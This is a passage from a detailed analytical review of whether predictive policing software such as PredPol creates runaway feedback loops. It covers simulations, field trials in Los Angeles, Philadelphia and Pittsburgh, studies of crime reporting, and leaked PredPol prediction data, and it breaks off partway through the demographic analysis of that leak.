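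Another objection is that the estimate of true drug crime assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum says in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), while critics point out that people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. But a patrol is more likely to come across drugs in the street than indoors, and the study has no independent map of street drug use. Public drug use could explain some of the 200-fold difference, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to explain all of it. The second run avoids this problem because it only compares forecasts with and without the extra crimes.

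### False hot spots from random crime

The Oakland simulation started from records that were already skewed. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a feedback loop could also start from records with no skew.

One simulation scattered crimes at random over an artificial city of 1,600 cells. Police recorded a baseline share of the crimes in every cell, 30% in most runs, and a larger share in cells where PredPol's published model forecast more crime. The program refitted the model to the updated records every day.

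Crime was equally likely in every cell, but after 48 days the cells had separated into two groups, one with heavily inflated records and one without. Chance clusters of records were enough to start the loop, and the separation was visible by day 10. The cells did not separate when Chapman and colleagues raised the background recording rate and lowered the maximum, which left fewer records for patrols to add.

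The loop probably formed so quickly because of how the researchers set up the simulation. In one run, they generated 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. They also started the model with only five days of records. By day 10, the records influenced by the forecast covered twice as many days as the original ones. A police force with several years of records would see a much slower change.

Chapman and colleagues also tried more realistic crime numbers drawn from British police data. They say the data come from Kent, but the area they name, Hackney, is a London borough. These numbers put far fewer crimes in each cell, and the feedback loop was weaker. Recorded crime also had little relation to true crime in this run, and they call the results inconclusive on bias.

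### Whether the model or the data is to blame

Chapman and colleagues concluded that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data. PredPol's model assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely, so in their view it tends to find clusters whether or not they exist. Other researchers attribute the bias to the data. A study of Bogotá, for example, found similar skew with two different models when victims in some districts reported less crime than victims in others.

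Semsar and colleagues reject the argument that PredPol's model caused the false hot spots. They suggest that the hot spots may have appeared because police could go to only the ten top-ranked areas, but in the simulation the recording rate rose gradually with the forecast across the whole grid. Their stronger objection is that the same model produced no false hot spots when Chapman and colleagues ran a test in which police had no effect on recording. In that test, PredPol correctly treated the random crime as background.

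A better test of the model would keep the crime and the patrols the same and change only the forecasting method. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes such a test in a simulated city with two districts that had equal crime and no reports from residents. One district started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%.

When FRA allocated patrols in proportion to past records, the split stayed at 20 to 80, as the urn model predicts. FRA then replaced this calculation with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method that estimates the probability of an outcome from past frequencies. Within about 40 weeks, all the patrols were in the second district.

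Even when the patrols started out evenly divided, naive Bayes eventually sent all of them to one district. Each of the two districts ended up with all the patrols in five of the ten runs. The shift took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in another. Logistic regression, another standard method, behaved the same way. FRA attributes this to the methods overreacting to random variation in the data. It adds that the simulation includes no people who could question the forecasts.

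Both sides are partly right. A feedback loop can occur only when crime records depend on patrols, as the test without police recording showed. When they do, the forecasting method can determine whether the loop preserves a skew or amplifies it.

### How the allocation rule changes the result

FRA also varied crime, reporting and visibility in the two-district city. When residents reported nothing, a district with less crime could get all the patrols if its crimes were easier for officers to see. Equal reporting in both districts weakened the loop. But if the districts had nearly equal crime and residents of the one with less crime reported it more than twice as readily, that district could end up with more of the patrols. The starting split of patrols mattered least of the factors FRA tested.

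A second FRA simulation gave almost the opposite result. All 25 neighbourhoods had the same true crime rate, but five started with 50% more recorded crime than the rest. The simulation used a self-exciting model like PredPol's and sent most patrols to the five neighbourhoods with the highest forecasts. After a year, forecasts had risen further in the neighbourhoods that started with more recorded crime and fallen in the others, and this pattern lasted through the second year. FRA says the historical records completely dominated the outcome. In another run, true crime rates differed between neighbourhoods and the starting records matched them, but after a year the forecasts exaggerated the differences.

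The allocation rule probably explains much of the contrast, because police who send most of their patrols to the top five neighbourhoods learn little about the other 20.

FRA also assumed that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to enter the records. With an advantage that large, a neighbourhood in the top five will rarely lose its place to one with the same amount of crime. FRA describes the figure as only an assumption and held it constant to make the results easier to interpret.

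### PredPol and hot spot maps in Baltimore

Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts have often planned patrols from the same data that forecasting software uses. A practical question for a police force is therefore whether the software does better or worse than the hot spot maps it would replace. Semsar and colleagues compared the two by running PredPol's published formula and kernel density maps on crime records from Baltimore. One version of the map used the previous month of records, and another used a year.

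The simulations started on 1 January 2019 with a year of real records and ran for 300 days. Every day, the program distributed officers among neighbourhoods according to the forecast. It then took the crimes the city had recorded that day and determined at random which ones the simulated police would find out about.

Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance between them and three had 87.5%. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes, and in the other half they reported none. If each crime counts only once, a neighbourhood with 40% reporting records 70% of its crimes with one officer, compared with 40% with none.

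Semsar and colleagues also varied the number of officers (40 or 400) and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults). They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. They measured racial fairness by comparing police presence in neighbourhoods where Black residents were the largest group with police presence in White neighbourhoods, in absolute terms and relative to crime. They calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to see how unevenly officers were distributed across all neighbourhoods.

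Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six settings, and the least inequality between neighbourhoods in six. Semsar and colleagues then added runs with reporting rates of 20% and 60% and calculated the average differences across all the rates:

| Measure | PredPol compared with one-year map | PredPol compared with one-month map |
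|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes detected | 4.6% higher | 27.5% higher |
| Racial gap in police presence relative to crime | 9.7% smaller | 5.3% smaller |
| Inequality in officers between neighbourhoods | 0.3% smaller | 11.5% smaller |

These are relative differences, so if officers using the one-year map detected 50% of crimes, officers using PredPol would detect about 52%. PredPol clearly outperforms the one-month map, but the one-year map is nearly as accurate as PredPol and even closer to it on inequality between neighbourhoods. Much of PredPol's benefit could therefore come from using a longer history.

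PredPol's lead in accuracy also disappeared during the simulation. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in all eight settings, under the one-month map in six, and under the one-year map in three.

Inequality in the distribution of officers also changed more than twice as fast under PredPol as under the one-year map. This speed includes improvements as well as deterioration, so faster change doesn't necessarily mean growing bias. Two of the four fairness measures changed faster under PredPol than under the one-month map, and the other two changed more slowly.

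How long each method keeps old records probably explains much of this. The one-year map keeps using records from before the simulation, when the police are assumed to have known about every crime. After a month, the one-month map has dropped all of those records. PredPol keeps them but gives more weight to recent events. The urn model likewise drifted much faster when old records disappeared.

Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could become less fair than hot spot maps beyond the 300 days they simulated. They stopped there because real crime patterns also change over time, which would make it hard to isolate the loop's effect. Their warning is an extrapolation, though the change in accuracy by the last day gives it some support.

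### Drift towards White neighbourhoods

In the Baltimore simulations, PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings when it used aggravated assault records, but towards White neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes.

Semsar and colleagues also listed the neighbourhoods that most often had a larger share of the police than of the crime. With assault records, Downtown came first, and the others on the list were Black neighbourhoods such as Sandtown-Winchester. When PredPol used all crime records, most of the neighbourhoods on its list were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. This is partly because, among the neighbourhoods with the most crime, the White ones had a much larger share of all crimes than of assaults.

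Black neighbourhoods received more officers on average in most of the simulations, even when officers drifted towards White neighbourhoods. In some settings, the racial gap narrowed because officers were moving away from the group of neighbourhoods that started with more of them. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the gap might have closed and then reversed in a longer simulation.

These results contradict the idea that forecasts from police records always drift towards Black neighbourhoods, but not the Oakland study, which used drug records from a different city.

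The 50% detection rate makes it hard to say how large these effects would be in practice. Semsar and colleagues chose it as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate. But one officer can't detect half the burglaries in a neighbourhood, so the simulation probably overstates the loop for crimes that the police rarely discover themselves. The settings without reports from residents are even less realistic for burglary and are closer to describing drug crime.

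### A ratio of 15,714

Barman and Barman (2026) report far more extreme disparities for Baltimore in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that learns to imitate its training data. The network generated 60 patrol positions each month from the locations of recorded crimes, and each patrol had an 85% chance of detecting a crime within 700 feet. Barman and Barman assigned each crime to a racial group based on the neighbourhood's make-up, then divided the Black group's detection rate by the White group's. The ratio averaged 0.08 in 2018 and 15,714 in 2019.

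Their simulation has no feedback loop, although they describe its results as evidence of a runaway loop in real city data. Every month, they retrained the network on that month's real crime records, and they never added the simulated detections to the training data.

The figure of 15,714 is also misleading, because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The average difference between the two detection rates in 2019 was only 1.6 percentage points. In the most extreme month, the ratio was 35,582. Since a detection rate can't exceed 100%, the simulated police must have detected fewer than one in 35,000 of the crimes in the White group. Baltimore recorded about 4,000 crimes a month, so the simulated police must have detected none in that group, and the program presumably used a tiny number in place of zero.

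Barman and Barman say that the extreme values do not come from an unstable model. However, their sensitivity tests give a ratio of about 0.08 for the same city, year and settings, and another experiment starts from 0.51. The combinations of city, year, month and method they list add up to 88 runs, not the 264 they report. They set the rate at which residents report crime at 52.1%, but the source they cite for it is a Pew Research Center page about public knowledge of political parties.

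At most, the results suggest that 60 patrols cover so little of a city that small changes in their locations can cause large swings in detection rates. The results provide no evidence about feedback loops.

### Why the results differ

The other simulations differ in several ways that affect the strength of the loop:

| Simulation | Crime | Effect of police on records | Who gets the patrols | Length |
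|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Drug records from Oakland | 20% more crimes recorded | Top-ranked squares | 1 year |
| Chapman and colleagues | Mainly random artificial crime | Recording rate rises with the forecast | All cells, according to forecast | 48 days |
| FRA, two districts | Artificial crime | Detection five times as likely | Districts in proportion to forecast | Up to 20 years |
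| FRA, 25 neighbourhoods | Artificial crime | Detection five times as likely | Mostly the top five | Nearly 3 years |
| Semsar and colleagues | All crimes or assaults in Baltimore | 50% chance of detection per officer | Neighbourhoods according to forecast | 300 days |

The most important of these differences may be how much a patrol adds to an area's crime records. If a force always sends its only patrol to the top-ranked area, this determines how much more crime an unpatrolled area must have before the patrol moves there. If the patrol adds 20% to the records, as in the Oakland simulation, the unpatrolled area must have just over 20% more crime. With one officer in Baltimore and 40% of crimes reported, it must have 75% more. If police are five times as likely to learn of a crime where they patrol, it must have five times as much. The same software could therefore make small mistakes in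 one simulation and very large ones in another. None of these studies measured how much a real patrol adds to the records.

The ratio of new records to old ones is a better measure of how far a feedback loop has progressed than the number of days simulated. In Chapman and colleagues' artificial city, which had five days of past records, the loop appeared within ten days. In Baltimore, the one-year map had changed relatively little after 300 days.

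The type of crime determines where the initial records are and how many of them can come from residents. Oakland's drug records were extremely concentrated, and the study had no separate residents' reports to correct them. Baltimore's records of all crimes were more spread out, and half of the simulation settings included residents' reports at the same rate in every neighbourhood.

### When police records stand in for the truth

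Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's crime database as a complete list of the city's crimes, though they acknowledge that it isn't one. Their fairness measures therefore compare policing with recorded crime rather than all crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries, but the database contains 60 from one and 30 from the other. In a simulation based on that database, a two-to-one split of officers would count as perfectly fair. An equal split, which would match the true number of burglaries, would count as over-policing the second neighbourhood.

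Applying a uniform reporting rate doesn't solve the problem. If residents report 40% of the crimes in the database, the simulation has 24 reports from one neighbourhood and 12 from the other, which is still two to one. This kind of simulation can measure how far a forecast moves from the original records, but it misses inherited skew, the error already in those records, which accounted for most of the disparity in Oakland.

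Artificial crime data avoids this difficulty because the researchers know where every crime happened, but its patterns aren't those of any real city. Of these researchers, only Lum and Isaac compared a real city's police records with an outside source. Their comparison covers only drug offences and relies on national survey results to estimate drug use in individual parts of Oakland.

The simulations also leave out deterrence, because they replay a fixed list of past crimes that simulated patrols can discover but not prevent. A patrol therefore can't lower an area's count and then move elsewhere, as one did in the two-area example. To predict whether a real city would have a feedback loop, researchers would need to study real patrols and measure how many extra incidents they record and how many they prevent.

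## What field trials and natural experiments show

Studies of real police forces can estimate how many incidents a patrol adds to the records and how many it prevents, as long as something other than crime determines where the officers go.

Most comparisons between places fail this condition, because cities with more crime tend to hire more officers. *Police numbers and crime rates* (Bradford, 2011) describes an earlier survey of 36 papers, of which 15 found more crime where there were more police and only 10 found less. Crime figures and police numbers affect each other, a difficulty these studies share with forecasting programs.

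### When an outside event moves the police

In a natural experiment, an outside event moves officers for reasons unrelated to recent crime. After a terrorist bombing in Buenos Aires, police guarded every block with a Jewish institution. Car thefts fell sharply on those blocks but did not change appreciably one or two blocks away. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) covers the six weeks after the July 2005 bombings, when police deployment in central London rose by more than 30%. Crime there fell significantly compared with outer London.

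Bradford reviewed 13 studies, including these two, and estimated that a 10% increase in officers typically reduces property crime by 3%. The evidence on violent crime was weaker. Bradford also warned that sudden surges after terrorist attacks are a poor guide to everyday policing, and that offenders may notice a surge more readily than a small cut.

Most of these studies measured recorded crime, which Bradford sees as a weakness because the records may not match changes in actual crime. But forecasts also use recorded crime, so it is the right measure for studying the feedback loop. If recorded property crime falls 3% when the number of officers rises 10%, deterrence outweighs the additional crimes that the extra officers record, and the area's next forecast will be lower. These estimates are mostly for whole cities or boroughs, though, and a patrol on one street corner may have a different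 effect.

### Whether more police leads to more reporting

Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, tested whether victims report more crime when a city has more officers. He used three methods, each with an obvious flaw, to see whether they gave similar answers.

One study compared 26 large US cities in the early 1970s, when the government interviewed about 10,000 households in each. Interviewers asked what crimes the household had suffered and whether anyone had told the police. In a city with 10% more officers per resident, the reporting rate for robbery was about 1.1% higher. For household theft the estimate was 1.5%, which would raise the rate from 26.0% to 26.4%. Only the robbery estimate was statistically significant.

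Levitt then used a national survey covering 1973 to 1991. It did not identify the victims' cities, so he grouped the victims by city size. Having 10% more officers was associated with reporting rates 1.2% to 1.9% higher, but these estimates were not statistically significant either.

The third method used police records alone. Police learn of almost every murder, so if extra officers lead to more recording of other crimes, the ratio of those crimes to murders should rise. In 59 cities, having 10% more officers was associated with a ratio that was 4% higher for burglary, 3% higher for assault and 1% higher for robbery. The ratio did not rise for car theft, which most owners already report for insurance reasons. This method works only if police prevent murder and other crimes equally well.

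Of Levitt's 30 estimates of how police numbers affect crime reporting, 28 were positive, though only nine were significant. The median estimate was a 1.2% rise in reporting for 10% more officers. In a typical large city, that would mean about five more recorded serious crimes for each extra officer.

Levitt's median can be compared with Bradford's figure for property crime. If recorded crime falls by 3% while the share of crimes that are recorded rises by 1.2%, actual crime has fallen by a little over 4%. More reporting would then make the deterrent effect look smaller in recorded crime, but would not reverse it. Levitt also concluded that the reporting effect was too small to explain why so many earlier studies had found no link between police numbers and crime.

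### Police records against victim surveys

Police don't record every crime the public reports. According to *Crime is up* (2018), by the Police Foundation, a British think tank, police in England and Wales recorded only five or six of every ten comparable crimes that the public reported between 1981 and 1999. *The shifting sands of recorded crime*, also by the Police Foundation, describes how London police went from recording 40% of the violent incidents phoned in by the public to recording 75% within two years. Even if violence and calls had stayed the same, that change would have nearly doubled the count.

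Levitt's highest estimates came from the method that captured recording by police as well as reporting by victims, and he suspected that larger forces record more of what victims tell them. *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2012) tested this in 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. It estimated the effect of police numbers first with police records and then with the British Crime Survey, which asks people about crimes they have suffered.

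The survey and police records gave similar results for property crime but not for violent crime. The survey showed that more police reduced violence, but more police also increased the share of violence that was recorded, which hid much of the reduction in police records. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), attributes the discrepancy to how police recorded violent incidents, not to how often the public reported them. To separate the effect of police on crime from the effect of crime on police numbers, it uses the difference between each area's actual staffing and the level the government's funding formula predicted.

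A police force that adds officers to a violent area could therefore reduce violence but see little change in its count of violent incidents. It would then have no reason, based on its data, to move the officers elsewhere. Counts of burglary and theft, by contrast, fall along with the crimes themselves.

Evidence from the Netherlands supports the deterrent part of this account. In *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution*, Vollaard and Koning used a large victim survey and found that more police reduced property crime, violent crime and public disorder. Because the data came from victims, how police record crime could not have affected the result.

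### Crimes that victims report and crimes that officers find

Drug and disorder offences should respond differently to patrols, because officers discover most of them. The clearest test is Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*, which randomly divided 41 railway stations in south-west England into two groups for six months. Unarmed security guards made directed patrols at 21 of them, and the other 20 carried on as usual. The guards' trackers recorded 2,834 visits to the first group and 1,415 to the second.

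The researchers counted reported incidents, such as theft and assault, separately from discovered ones, such as drug possession and ticket fraud. With the extra patrols, victims and witnesses made 16% fewer reports across whole stations. Police detections were 49% higher at the target locations, which were the platforms or bicycle sheds with the most past crime.

So the same patrols moved the two kinds of record in opposite directions. But the increase in detections is based on small numbers. The averages Ariel and colleagues report imply about 44 detections at the treated stations' target locations and 25 at the other stations' target locations. Across whole stations, there was no clear change in detections.

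The change in the count also depended on the size of the area. At the target locations, reports from victims barely changed, so the extra detections probably raised the total count slightly, but the total for the whole station fell. A forecast for small grid cells might therefore keep sending guards to the same bicycle shed, while a forecast for whole stations, using the same records, would send them somewhere else.

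Two police patrol trials in London also counted what the public reported. In *Testing hot-spots police patrols against no-treatment controls*, officers patrolled 57 of the 115 Underground platforms with the most crime, none of which had previously had regular patrols. They visited for 15 minutes, four times a day, four days a week. Over six months, calls from the public were 21% lower than on the other 58 platforms, and nearly all of this reduction came when no officer was there. In the second trial, at bus stops, patrols made no significant difference to the number of crimes victims reported within 50 metres, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of evaluations.

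*The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known foot patrol trial, held in Philadelphia in the summer of 2009. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 120 violent hot spots, and new recruits patrolled them on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Over 12 weeks, violent crime was 23% lower in the patrolled areas than in the others. After subtracting crimes that moved nearby, the patrols prevented about 53 violent crimes. The recruits also stopped far more pedestrians and made more arrests.

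If Philadelphia had planned its next patrols from reports of violence, the patrolled areas would have dropped in priority, whereas using stops or arrests would have raised them. The trial can't show what would have happened under either approach over several years, and few forces could sustain that much patrolling for long.

### Whether police violence stops people from calling

How officers behave may affect crime records as much as how many officers there are. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, studied emergency calls in Milwaukee after the press reported that police had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over more than a year, with the greatest effect in Black neighbourhoods.

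Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the data and found that the result depended on an outlier in the final week. Without that week, the effect on calls was not statistically significant, and a plot of the raw data showed no drop around the date of the story. Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply the same year.

If they are right, harsh policing can lower an area's incident count without lowering its crime. It would also make police rely more on incidents that officers discover, the condition under which the urn model misplaced the most patrols. Zoorob's objection is serious enough that the Milwaukee figures can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

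### The Los Angeles trial

Unlike these studies, a trial by the Los Angeles police tested a forecasting program. It ran in three divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the PredPol method and a human analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map of each division, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map, and they used their car computers to log their time in the boxes.

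With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% under the analysts'. Only the first reduction was statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) begin *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by crediting the algorithm with preventing twice as much crime, but later concede that the estimates are too imprecise to show that it did better than the analysts.

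Their own study looked at who was arrested during the trial. Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with an analyst's. The total number of arrests did not rise either. Inside the boxes, however, there were about twice as many arrests under the algorithm:

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
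|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

North Hollywood had fewer days with the algorithm's map than with the analysts', and the table adjusts for this.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were clearly lower in Foothill and not significantly different in the other two divisions. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors.

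Across the three divisions, Black people accounted for 82 of 169 arrests (49%) in the analysts' boxes and 182 of 326 (56%) in the algorithm's. A statistical test comparing the two within each division found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real one because some of the numbers were tiny. In Foothill, for example, there were two arrests of Black people in the analysts' boxes and nine in the algorithm's.

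The ethnic mix of arrests can also stay stable while the number of people affected changes. Arrests of Black people more than doubled inside the boxes but fell slightly across the three divisions. The algorithm seems to have changed where the police made arrests more than how many they made.

Dividing arrests by crimes brings back the problem of censored feedback. The calculation uses crimes from police records, and Brantingham and colleagues included every type. If officers in a box discover ten drug offences and make ten arrests, both numbers rise by ten. The arrest rate may then look normal even if the patrol produced all the extra records. The study therefore doesn't show whether a box had more crime or the police found more of it.

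In this trial, extra drug arrests could not have influenced later forecasts, because the program used only burglary and vehicle crime. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems of this kind, and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

### Why daily randomisation misses a slow loop

Choosing at random each day between the algorithm's map and the analysts' map, as in the Los Angeles trial, is a good way to compare their same-day results. But a feedback loop works through records that build up over many days, and the algorithm and the analysts shared those records, so the trial could not separate each map's contribution to a loop.

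Suppose a trial randomly assigns officers either an algorithm's map or an analyst's map each day, and each day with the algorithm's map adds one extra record in area A. After 100 days, half of them with the algorithm's map, A has 50 extra records. On day 101, the algorithm uses all 50, and so does an analyst who consults the database. Even with the analyst's map, officers may go to A because of what earlier patrols found there. Comparing the two kinds of day will show the one extra record added each day the algorithm's map is used, but it will miss the effect of the 50 earlier records because they influence both maps.

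The trial was also short compared with the program's 365-day lookback period. It lasted 172 days in Foothill, so even on the last day, more than half of the records dated from before the trial. Only about a quarter came from trial days that used the algorithm's map, assuming each of the two maps was used on about half the days. Southwest's trial lasted 239 days, but it also ended before all the pre-trial records had dropped out of the lookback period.

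Like the program, analysts use past crime to choose hot spots. If both methods kept sending officers to the same over-recorded places, the trial would find no difference between them. It could therefore show that the program was no worse than the analysts without showing that either was free of feedback.

### Choosing the forecasts in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's police ran a later trial that took the feedback loop into account. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, worried that patrols would discover drug offences, which would then justify more patrols. They therefore forecast non-domestic homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, which victims and witnesses tend to report whether or not officers are nearby.

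This choice protects against the effect of patrols discovering more crime, but less against the recording effect that Vollaard and Hamed found for violence. It also applies only to the crimes the program was trying to predict. One of the two forecasts used in the trial also used records of public drunkenness, disorderly conduct, liquor violations and trespass. Officers have much discretion over such offences, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues list disorderly conduct among those associated with over-policing. If patrols recorded more disorder in an area, the model could predict more violence there. The researchers did exclude arrests and records of drug offences.

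They compared ten forecasting methods on five years of Pittsburgh data, using cells 500 feet across. They scored accuracy by how much violent crime each method captured in the highest-ranked 1% of the city. To see how widely each method would spread patrols, they also calculated an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all hot spot selections that went to cell $i$. A programme that always divides its selections equally between the same four cells has an entropy of 2, and one that uses 16 cells equally has an entropy of 4. Raising 2 to the power of $H$ therefore gives an equivalent number of equally used cells, which is easier to interpret:

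| Method | Accuracy score | Entropy | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1.31 | 6.38 | 83 |
| Neural network with past counts | 1.23 | 8.42 | 343 |
| Kernel density map | 1.06 | 6.83 | 114 |
| Self-exciting point process | 0.87 | 6.34 | 81 |

The simple moving average was the most accurate of the ten methods. A self-exciting model of the kind used in PredPol was the least accurate, though Mohler and colleagues designed theirs for burglary, and this test used violent crime.

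The moving average also chose nearly the same places every week. One per cent of Pittsburgh is about 70 cells, so a list that never changed would have an equivalent number of about 70. The moving average's equivalent number was only 83. Almost 70% of its selections were cells that stayed on the list for the entire three-year test.

For the trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used a 12-month moving average to find chronic hot spots, where crime stays high for years. To find temporary ones, they trained the neural network to predict how far violence in a cell would exceed the cell's own 12-month average. Training it this way raised the entropy to 10.53, equivalent to about 1,480 cells, but captured less crime. A programme with equal numbers of each kind of hot spot captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's violent crime.

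Predicting how far a cell's count will exceed its own average could also weaken a feedback loop. If regular patrols add two records a month to a cell, its monthly average rises by two within a year, and the added records no longer count as excess. New patrols could still inflate predictions in the first few months, before the average catches up.

Entropy measures how concentrated the patrols are, but a researcher needs other evidence to find out why. A program that picked cells by lottery would score higher than any of these methods, so high entropy doesn't prove that a forecast is fair or accurate. Low entropy can also occur without a feedback loop, because some street corners really do have violent crime year after year.

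### What the Pittsburgh patrols achieved

The trial ran from November 2017 to November 2018. At any time, the program had 36 hot spots covering 0.5% of the city, half of them chronic and half temporary. Fitzpatrick and colleagues split each of the city's six police zones in two and switched the patrols from one half to the other every week. The program also selected hot spots in the half not assigned patrols that week, but the researchers did not tell the police where they were. Treated hot spots received an average of 12.9 proactive patrols a week, and the others received 1.9.

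Police recorded 71 serious violent crimes in the treated hot spots and 95 in the comparison group, a reduction of 25.3%. Chronic hot spots had 61 crimes in the treated group and 80 in the comparison group, while temporary ones had 10 and 15. The percentage reduction was larger in temporary hot spots, but it is much less reliable because there were so few crimes there. Foot patrols accounted for the benefit, while car patrols had no measurable effect on violence. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring cells.

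At any time there were equal numbers of temporary and chronic hot spots, but over the year the temporary ones covered 9.0% of the city and the chronic ones 1.8%. No temporary hot spot had patrols for more than 15% of the year.

Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Under police policy, officers were supposed to talk with residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. With so few arrests, the patrols would have added almost nothing to a forecast that used arrest records. However, officers can record an offence without arresting anyone, so the arrest count doesn't measure how many incidents they discovered.

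The fall in violence in Pittsburgh is more informative about a feedback loop than the arrests are. The comparison hot spots came from the same forecasts, so they show what the records would have looked like without the extra patrols. The patrols lowered the count that the program predicted, so their immediate effect was to make a hot spot less likely to reappear on the list. Pittsburgh therefore met the deterrence condition from the mathematical models for one group of crimes.

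The trial couldn't show whether this would continue in a permanent programme, which the city later abandoned. The weekly switch moved patrols out of every hot spot, however high its forecast, interrupting any loop that might have formed. As in Los Angeles, treated and untreated areas also shared one forecasting system, so records from treated weeks influenced where it placed the comparison hot spots.

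### What a trial would need to test the loop

A trial of the feedback loop would have to randomise whole districts and keep them in the same group for a long time. In one group, the program would update its forecasts from all new records, as usual. In the other, it might use only residents' reports, or ignore records made after the trial began. Each group would need a separate model trained only on its own districts, so that records from one group could not affect forecasts in the other.

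Blattman, Green and colleagues note that more than 90% of US police agencies use some form of hot spots policing, so most districts without forecasting software probably have a feedback loop too. Ordinary policing would therefore be a poor comparison in a trial of such loops, and researchers would need to design a comparison group without one.

The trial should last longer than the program's lookback period. If that period is 12 months, the original records take a year to drop out, and the full effect of the loop could take longer to appear. Two or three years would be a reasonable minimum. The force would also have to log where officers went and whether each record began with a call or an officer, as in the railway trial.

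The researchers couldn't judge the outcome from police records alone, because the question is whether those records have drifted away from the underlying incidents. They would need a separate measure, such as a victim survey, in every district. Evidence of runaway feedback would be a steady concentration of patrols in the first group that the survey results did not justify and that did not appear in the second group. Surveys need many interviews to detect small differences, so the districts would have to be much larger than a 500-foot cell.

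Such a trial would raise an ethical problem. Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that keeping areas in fixed treatment and control groups for long may give one group too much policing and the other too little. They recommend switching the groups regularly, as Pittsburgh did, but regular switching prevents a loop from building up. A force could reduce the risk by setting limits on patrols in advance and stopping the trial if the survey showed that one group was suffering.

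Even without a new trial, researchers could use existing data to estimate how much a patrol adds to the records, a number that had to be assumed in every simulation. In Los Angeles, the program chose its 20 boxes even on days when officers received the analyst's map. Researchers could compare the number of incidents that officers discovered in the program's boxes on those days with the number on days when officers received the program's map. Pittsburgh's comparison hot spots would allow the same calculation for drug and disorder offences.

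## What the records of deployed systems show

A trial long enough to test for a feedback loop would take years, but many police forces have already used forecasting software and kept some of the records that such a trial would produce. These records cover dozens of cities, some of them for nearly three years. They have many gaps, and investigators could often see what the software predicted but not where officers went. This matters because a forecast that officers ignore can't create a feedback loop, even if it repeatedly flags the same neighbourhoods.

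### The leaked PredPol predictions

In 2020, reporters found that PredPol had left its customers' predictions in cloud storage without a password. The technology news site Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded 7.8 million of them, covering 70 jurisdictions. Their analysis, published in 2021, used only the predictions for the 38 American city and county forces with at least six months of data. That left 5.9 million predictions, made between February 2018 and January 2021.

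Each prediction was a box 500 feet wide that the software recommended for patrol during a particular shift. The reporters matched the boxes to census block groups, areas averaging about 1,600 residents. They ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of predictions, then compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with the population of the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
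|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Households with incomes under $45,000 were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions.

If the predictions had nothing to do with race, each group's share of residents in the most-targeted areas would be above average in roughly half of the jurisdictions, or about 19. The figure for Latino residents, 21, is close to that, while the figures for White residents are far from it. The Markup also reports that the most-targeted areas had a higher share of "Black or Latino" residents in 32 jurisdictions. If that figure counts every jurisdiction where either group's share was above average, chance alone could produce about 28.

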